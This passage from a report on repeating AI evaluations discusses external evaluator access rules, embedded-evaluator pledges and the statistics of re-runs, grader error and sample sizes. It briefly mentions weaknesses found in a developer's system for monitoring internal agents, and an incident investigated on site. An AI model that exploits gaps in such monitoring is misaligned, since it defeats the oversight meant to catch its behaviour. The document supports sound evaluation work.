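The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires signatories to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models. In their January paper, Charnock and colleagues interpret the Code to mean that evaluators should get at least 20 business days for most tests and, where appropriate, training data, test sets and the results of earlier evaluations. On their reading, evaluators also have to check how well safeguards hold up under attack. Test sets and earlier results would be particularly useful for a re-run. But "appropriate" can be interpreted in many ways, and Charnock and colleagues acknowledge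 that others may read the Code differently.

In the United States, Illinois' SB 315 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, including how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. The developers must also hire a third party to audit their compliance every year, according to the September paper by Charnock and colleagues. An auditor could apparently do this by checking that the company followed its published procedures, without rerunning any tests.

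### The pledges of September 2026

Some developers have voluntarily promised more than these duties require. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with much the same access as its employees. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar commitment. Earlier that year, one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses.

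In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive such access and would publish its results. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, gives some of the terms. Anthropic can't block METR's publications, but it can ask METR to remove narrow categories of information, such as customer data. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

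METR is the only evaluator in the top tier of Anthropic's three-tier system. SecureBio is in the bottom tier, where evaluators need Anthropic's permission to publish. The permission requirement is a serious weakness for replication, because if a company can withhold repeat evaluations that contradict its own results, the published ones will agree with the company too often, even if every evaluator is honest.

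On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including Apollo, Goodfire and METR. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. He thinks it may still satisfy the White House Accord, in which several developers pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

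Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that external evaluators need to work inside AI companies, because tests of a model's final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which happened much earlier in development. Apollo has a stake in this work, but the point about timing is sound. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such arrangements may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies give their findings little weight.

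Embedded evaluators are well placed to repeat a developer's tests, because the snapshots, task-level results and live configuration are already inside the company. But in their September paper, Charnock and colleagues give these evaluators other priorities: the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on what those agents can do, and the alignment of the models. Being on site also doesn't guarantee access. When METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident, they could not query the model involved.

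## Choosing a design, an estimator and a sample size

An outside team with six days inside a company can't do every kind of re-run on every task. It has to decide which question it most needs to answer, which largely determines how to repeat the evaluation and which statistic to report.

| Question | Design | Estimator | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the score repeat? | Original-conditions re-run | Half the gross difference rate (GDR) for response variance; the index of inconsistency for its share of the total | Cached outputs, a shared outage, a changed snapshot |
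| Is the score right about what the model can do? | Expert re-run on a random sample of tasks | Net difference rate (NDR) for bias | Experts who make the same mistakes as the first team |
| What will users meet? | Deployment-conditions re-run | Rate of harmful events, weighted by traffic and corrected for the grader's errors | Error rates borrowed from another system; new kinds of use |

An original-conditions re-run is usually the cheapest of these, and the other re-runs are hard to interpret without it. If identical runs of a test often differ by 5 points, a 5-point gain from a better scaffold could be luck. The GDR also determines how many tasks a later comparison needs. However, an original-conditions re-run can't show that a score is correct, because a wrong score can also repeat.

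The NDR is worth calculating even when an evaluator only wants to know what the model can do and could publish the experts' score alone. It lets the evaluator correct the old score for tasks the experts didn't repeat. A large NDR is also a reason to doubt the scores of every other system that went through the same procedure, even if the size of the correction doesn't carry over.

Harmful events are rare and graders make mistakes, so an estimate of how often users encounter these events has to be corrected for grader error. The evaluator has to measure the grader's error rates on the system being evaluated. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) argues that these rates can depend on the sequences of actions the grader reads, so rates measured on one agent can't be assumed to hold for another.

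The labels used to check the grader can also be wrong. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that when people mislabel some answers, comparing a grader with them measures agreement with those people instead of accuracy. Take the earlier invented grader, which catches 90% of harmful replies when 1 reply in 10,000 is harmful. Suppose the human labellers catch every harmful reply but wrongly mark 1 in 1,000 harmless replies as harmful. If the grader's mistakes are independent of the labellers' mistakes, the grader will appear to catch only about 8% of harmful replies, because most of the replies labelled harmful are actually harmless. Correcting for this requires knowing the labellers' error rates and assuming that the mistakes are independent.

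A release decision usually needs more than one of these re-runs. Suppose a developer plans extra protections for any model that can do 40% of a set of attack tasks. The invented system from earlier scored 30% and then 29%, so a repeat alone would suggest it is below the threshold. The experts got 44% from it, so it is probably above. A test of the product with its filters on might find no successful attack in thousands of sessions. Even if accurate, that result might not show what would happen if someone stole the weights or found a jailbreak. But a developer who saw only the 44% might hold back a product whose safeguards work well.

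All three re-runs take time, and a single design is enough when its result would settle the decision whatever the others found. For example, if experts confirm that a model has legitimately completed an attack that would be alarming at any success rate, nobody needs a repeat to know that the model can do it.

### When the design and the estimator don't match

Salvucci and colleagues give a table for surveys that matches each statistic to a type of reinterview. The gross difference rate (GDR) measures random error only in reinterviews where the answers are not reconciled, and the net difference rate (NDR) measures bias only where they are. With the other type of reinterview, each statistic is useful only for checking the assumptions.

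Suppose that run A succeeds on task $i$ with probability $P_{Ai}$ and run B succeeds with probability $P_{Bi}$. If the runs are independent, the chance that they disagree is

$$P_{Ai}(1-P_{Bi})+P_{Bi}(1-P_{Ai})=P_{Ai}(1-P_{Ai})+P_{Bi}(1-P_{Bi})+(P_{Ai}-P_{Bi})^2$$

Averaging over the $n$ tasks gives

$$E(\text{GDR})=\text{SRV}_A+\text{SRV}_B+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(P_{Ai}-P_{Bi})^2$$

When conditions are identical, the last term is zero and the GDR is twice the response variance on average. In an expert re-run the last term is positive, because the experts are trying to change the success rates. The three invented tasks have success rates of 0, 0.5 and 1 with the original scaffold, and 0.3, 0.8 and 1 with the better one. The response variance is 0.083 with the original scaffold and 0.123 with the better one, and the mean squared difference is 0.06. The expected GDR is the sum of these three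 numbers, 0.267. Half of this is 0.133, which overstates the original response variance by 60%.

Biemer gives a more general formula from Hansen, Hurwitz and Pritzker, in which chance errors on the two occasions can be correlated. In the notation used here, with $\rho$ as that correlation, it becomes

$$E(\text{GDR})=\text{SRV}_A+\text{SRV}_B-2\rho\sqrt{\text{SRV}_A\,\text{SRV}_B}+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(P_{Ai}-P_{Bi})^2$$

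Biemer writes the last term as the square of a single expected difference between the two occasions. In an AI evaluation it is safer to square the expected difference for each task and then average, because a new scaffold can make some tasks easier and others harder. These changes may cancel out and leave the NDR close to zero while the GDR rises.

A positive correlation lowers the GDR. Suppose the true response variance is 0.075 and the second run reuses saved responses on a random 40% of tasks. The correlation is then 0.4, and the expected GDR falls from 15% to 9%. The evaluator would conclude that the system is much more consistent than it is.

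A flaw that both runs share may not affect the formula's result. If a missing file makes a task fail every time, the runs agree on that task and it adds nothing to the GDR or the NDR, even though both results are wrong. Something similar seems to have happened in a 1995 US survey of adult education that Salvucci and colleagues describe. A standard reinterview found that answers about taking part in courses were consistent, with an average GDR of 5.5% and no statistically significant net differences on those questions. But when specially trained interviewers held long, open conversations with another group of respondents, they found substantial underreporting. Some people may have thought in both the original interview and the reinterview that only formal courses counted.

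For the same reason, the NDR from an original-conditions re-run has an expected value of zero no matter how large the bias is, so it does not estimate bias. It can, however, show that conditions failed to match, as in a 1993 survey about children's readiness for school. Of 55 questions, 15 had net differences large enough to look significant, when chance would produce about three. The survey's analysts therefore doubted whether its gross difference rates measured response variance properly.

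Even an expert re-run can give an NDR with the wrong sign. Using a statistical model, Biemer and Woltman estimated that the 1998 census rehearsal overstated the share of Hispanic respondents who were White by 9.7 percentage points, and that the follow-up survey overstated it by 15.2. The NDR is the difference between these two biases, −5.5 points, so the census appeared to understate that share when the follow-up was used as the standard. Similarly, if experts give a system so many hints that they inflate its score, the NDR could make an ordinary evaluation that was already too generous look too strict.

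Deployment conditions can also cause confusion. Suppose a system passes 60 of 200 attack tasks without filters and 3 with them. The NDR is 28.5 points, which is a good measure of the filters' effect on those particular requests. An evaluator who treated it as the bias of the capability score would wrongly conclude that the model can do only 1.5% of the tasks.

### Two separate subsamples

The adult-education survey could reveal an error of this kind because it used separate samples for the two purposes. It selected 1,289 people for the standard reinterview, which measured response variance, and 230 others for the conversations, which measured bias. Earlier rounds had tried to measure both with one sample by reconciling differences at the end of the reinterview, but this produced little extra information. The conversations were not a good way to measure response variance.

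Biemer and Woltman say running two separate reinterviews isn't practical or cost-effective when evaluating a census. The usual compromise is a single follow-up that meets neither set of assumptions. This objection is weaker for AI evaluations because an ordinary repeat often costs far less than an expert's time, so an evaluator who can afford the expert sample can usually afford the ordinary repeats too.

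An evaluator with 1,000 tasks might draw 300 at random to re-run under the original conditions and a different 200 for the experts. If the GDR in the first subsample is 15%, its standard error is 2.1 points, so the response variance is 0.075 with a standard error of 0.010. The expert subsample gives the NDR, with a standard error of about 3 points if the results resemble the invented expert table.

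If the experts also run their improved procedure twice on their 200 tasks, the evaluator can estimate how much the two procedures really differ from task to task:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(P_{Ai}-P_{Bi})^2\;\approx\;\text{GDR}_{AB}-\frac{\text{GDR}_{AA}+\text{GDR}_{BB}}{2}$$

Here $\text{GDR}_{AA}$ compares two ordinary runs, $\text{GDR}_{BB}$ compares two expert runs, and $\text{GDR}_{AB}$ compares an ordinary run with an expert one. A large value alongside a small NDR means the new procedure helps on some tasks and hurts on others, so the experts should look for the cause of the harm.

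A model with fixed weights doesn't remember earlier attempts, so both designs could use the same tasks, which would save money if each task is expensive to set up. But staff do remember them. Someone who has just found a broken task will be tempted to repair it before a repeat that is supposed to be identical, and an expert who has seen a task fail twice may be influenced by those failures when reviewing it. If the designs share tasks, the repeat should finish before the experts start. Separate samples also allow the kind of cross-check that exposed errors in the reconciled half of the Current Population Survey.

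### When neither run is correct

The expert subsample still relies on the experts being right. Latent class models, which treat both runs as fallible, drop that assumption.

The idea is easiest to see if no run ever records a false pass. Suppose that the system can do a share $\pi$ of the tasks, and that the runs miss shares $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ of those independently. With $p_A$ and $p_B$ as the two pass rates and $p_{11}$ as the share of tasks that pass in both,

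$$p_A=\pi(1-\theta_A),\quad p_B=\pi(1-\theta_B),\quad p_{11}=\pi(1-\theta_A)(1-\theta_B)\quad\Rightarrow\quad \pi=\frac{p_A\,p_B}{p_{11}}$$

In the invented expert table, the original run passed 30% of tasks, the experts passed 44%, and both passed the same 27%. The estimate of $\pi$ is $0.30\times0.44/0.27$, or about 49%, so the experts would have missed a tenth of the tasks the system can do. Ecologists use the same formula to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They tag one catch, release it, and see what share of a second catch has tags.

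The estimate leaves out tasks that both runs are bound to miss. If another 10% of the tasks were within the system's ability but had tests that rejected every correct solution, the true $\pi$ would be 59%, but the table would be the same and the estimate would still be 49%.

With false positives, there are five unknowns: the true success rate and each run's two error rates. A two-by-two table supplies only three independent proportions. Hui and Walter's 1980 solution, which Biemer and Woltman used, divides the sample into two groups that share the same error rates. This gives six proportions for six unknowns, so the model normally fits the data exactly and its assumptions cannot be tested. Measuring each item a third time removes the need for groups, but independence still cannot be tested.

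The choice of statistical model can change the estimate a lot. For the census rehearsal's question about multiple races, the usual formula gave an index of inconsistency of 83.1%, which mixes errors from the census form and the follow-up survey. Biemer estimated the index for the form alone at 44.6% using Hui and Walter's method, with Hispanic and non-Hispanic people as the two groups. A more detailed model that also used the three test sites and all five race categories gave 67.1%, so the estimate for the form is very uncertain.

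Biemer doubts that the two groups had equal error rates. The method also assumes that each case has a fixed true answer, so if it were applied to new attempts at a task, it would count the system's randomness as error. Latent class models are better suited to several gradings of the same transcript, because a transcript normally has one correct verdict.

But graders often make the same mistakes, which threatens the independence that these statistical models need. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025) had seven open-weight models judge whether answers were correct, ten times per answer. On a balanced set of answers, ten judgements by one model carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. In all 42 settings, a latent class model that assumed independence gave a 95% interval for the rate of wrongly accepted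 answers that missed the value calculated from human labels. It also understated the total error rate every time. Adding one parameter for the correlation raised the intervals' coverage to 90% on the balanced set, but estimating that parameter takes at least five judgements per answer.

Graders from different companies aren't independent either. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of responses with a known preferred answer. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they all erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The number of independent judges that $n$ correlated judges are worth is roughly

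$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}=\frac{3}{1+2\times0.56}\approx1.4$$

Some of this correlation could come from faulty labels, since accurate judges all seem wrong when the reference answer is wrong. Larger panels also make correlated errors, though. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas if their errors were independent, we would expect less than one such item in the whole set.

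Latent class models can also misestimate error rates even when their estimate of the success rate is accurate. *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024) applied Hui and Walter's method to two programs that predicted whether people earned over $50,000, using men and women as the groups. The estimated shares of high earners were close to the true ones, but none of the intervals for the programs' error rates contained the actual values.

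Groves objects that researchers generally cannot check empirically whether two measurements are independent. He recommends fitting several somewhat flawed models and trusting a conclusion more if it holds in all of them. Biemer himself recommends using latent class models to supplement the traditional methods. An AI evaluator could follow both suggestions by choosing measurements likely to fail for different reasons, such as a program that checks files and a person who reads transcripts. The evaluator could then use a small set of transcripts with carefully verified verdicts to measure how often both are wrong about the same transcript.

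### How many tasks?

To plan a comparison of two runs on the same tasks, the evaluator needs the smallest shift worth detecting, $\delta$, and a guess at the GDR. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the standard formula, which in the terms used here is

$$N=\frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2}+z_{1-\beta})^2\,(\text{GDR}-\delta^2)}{\delta^2}$$

The significance level $\alpha$ is usually 5%. The power, $1-\beta$, is the chance of detecting a shift of size $\delta$ if it exists. With 80% power, the two $z$ values add up to 2.80. For a GDR of 0.15 and a shift of 5 points, $N=7.85\times0.1475/0.0025$, or about 460 tasks.

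| GDR | Tasks to detect a 2-point shift | 5-point shift | 10-point shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 970 | 150 | Not possible |
| 15% | 2,940 | 460 | 110 |
| 30% | 5,880 | 930 | 230 |

The entry "not possible" appears because a score can't shift by 10 points if only 5% of outcomes change. Many published test sets have 40 to 200 tasks, so a single repeat can detect only large shifts.

Without task-level outcomes, the evaluator would need about 1,370 tasks instead of 460 to detect a change from 30% to 35%. Kotawala found a similar advantage in 40 comparisons of models on a public leaderboard, where matching reduced the number of questions needed by a median factor of 2.15.

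Common sample-size calculators can easily lead users to the wrong number of tasks for a paired comparison. With success rates of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3, the comparison needs 1,028 tasks. Three of the five calculators and formulas that Kotawala examined return a figure for independent groups. Users who follow a common rule and multiply that figure by one minus the correlation get 515.

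Related tasks increase the sample size needed. On MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 exam questions, Kotawala found that four of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten were too small to detect with 80% power. When Kotawala accounted for the grouping of questions by subject, the number rose to six.

Repeated runs can sometimes reduce the number of tasks needed. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a sample-size formula that allows several answers per question from each model. How much the repeats help depends on how the shift is spread across tasks. If a slower server lowers the success rate on every task by 5 points, running each version four times per task cuts the requirement from 460 tasks to about 115. If a missing file breaks 5% of the tasks completely and doesn't affect the rest, four runs cut it only to about 230, because repeats can't make up for having few broken tasks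 in the sample.

Showing that two runs match takes more tasks than detecting a difference. If there is truly no shift and the GDR is 15%, the evaluator needs about 630 tasks to have an 80% chance that the whole 95% interval lies within 5 points of zero. A team that finds no significant difference with 460 tasks therefore can't always claim to have confirmed the original score.

For an expert re-run, the evaluator usually wants a precise estimate more than a yes-or-no answer. With the variance in the invented expert table, about 280 tasks give a 95% interval of 5 points either side of the NDR, and 770 narrow it to 3 points. For rare events in deployment, precision depends on how many events the evaluator finds. A hundred confirmed events give an interval of plus or minus roughly 20% of the rate, and finding that many takes about a million replies if the rate is 10 per 100,000.

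### Ten attempts at a cyber range

Tests of dangerous capabilities often have far fewer trials than this. For example, AISI first reported that Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. A month later, AISI reported 6 of 10 for a newer checkpoint of the same model.

Completions doubled, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Fisher's exact test compares two small sets of successes and failures by calculating how often results at least this uneven would arise if both versions had the same success rate. Here, that would happen 37% of the time. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, ten attempts with each version would produce a significant difference only about 12% of the time. Raising that chance to 80% would take roughly 50 attempts with each version.

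The system changed, so the comparison is also not a repeat. Even identical rates would not have shown that the test was reliable, because bad luck could have offset an improvement in the model. To separate the two effects, AISI would have to rerun the old and new checkpoints over the same period, with enough attempts to measure how much each one's results vary.

AISI describes the newer checkpoint's cyber results as stronger. Its success on Cooling Tower, which the earlier version had failed, supports this and makes a real improvement plausible, although the difference between 3 and 6 doesn't establish one on its own. AISI could also compare the number of steps completed, which uses more of the information in each attempt. The earlier version averaged 22 of the 32 steps across all its attempts, including the failed ones.

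Ten attempts are enough for some decisions. The earlier version's first complete attack showed that it could take over an undefended simulated network without human help, so establishing that didn't require 40 more attempts. Those attempts would help to estimate the cost of a successful attack or determine whether a later version is better. No number of attempts on this range would show how the model performs against networks with active defenders, because the range has none.

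### Spending on repeats or on experts

More repeats do little to improve a badly biased evaluation, as the earlier example of a faulty scaffold showed. Suppose a system scores 30% on 200 tasks and the score is 14 points too low, as in the invented expert table. The variance of the score is $0.21/200=0.00105$. The squared bias is $0.14^2=0.0196$, about 19 times as large.

The table below compares ways to improve that score, assuming the experts are right and examine a random sample of the 200 tasks. The error is the typical distance between the estimate and the true success rate over the wider pool of tasks.

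| What the evaluator adds | Root-mean-square error, in points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.4 |
| Unlimited ordinary repeats | 14.2 |
| Expert re-runs of 10 tasks | 13.6 |
| Expert re-runs of 50 tasks | 6.3 |
| Expert re-runs of all 200 tasks | 3.5 |

Expert re-runs of ten tasks do slightly better than unlimited repeats of the full test. Even if each expert re-run costs as much as a hundred ordinary attempts, all ten would cost only as much as running the full test five more times.

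When the bias is small, repeating the ordinary runs works better than correcting the score with expert runs. If the score is only 2 points too low and the ordinary and expert runs disagree on 15% of tasks, the uncorrected score has a typical error of 3.8 points. Correcting it from 50 expert tasks raises the error to 5.8 points, because chance differences in the small sample add more error than the correction removes. Repeats are also better for measuring the variation itself, such as the chance of at least one success in ten attempts or the rate of a rare violation that is easy to confirm.

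The evaluator won't know the size of the bias in advance, so a reasonable plan is to repeat the whole test once, which gives the GDR, and then send about 70 randomly chosen tasks to the experts. A sample of that size would detect a 14-point bias about 80% of the time. If the experts find a large bias, the evaluator should have them examine more tasks and fix the procedure before anyone uses it again. If they find little or none, the interval will still extend about 9 points on either side of the estimate, so the evaluator can rule out a large error but not a moderate one. Whether that is good enough depends on how far the score is from the threshold.
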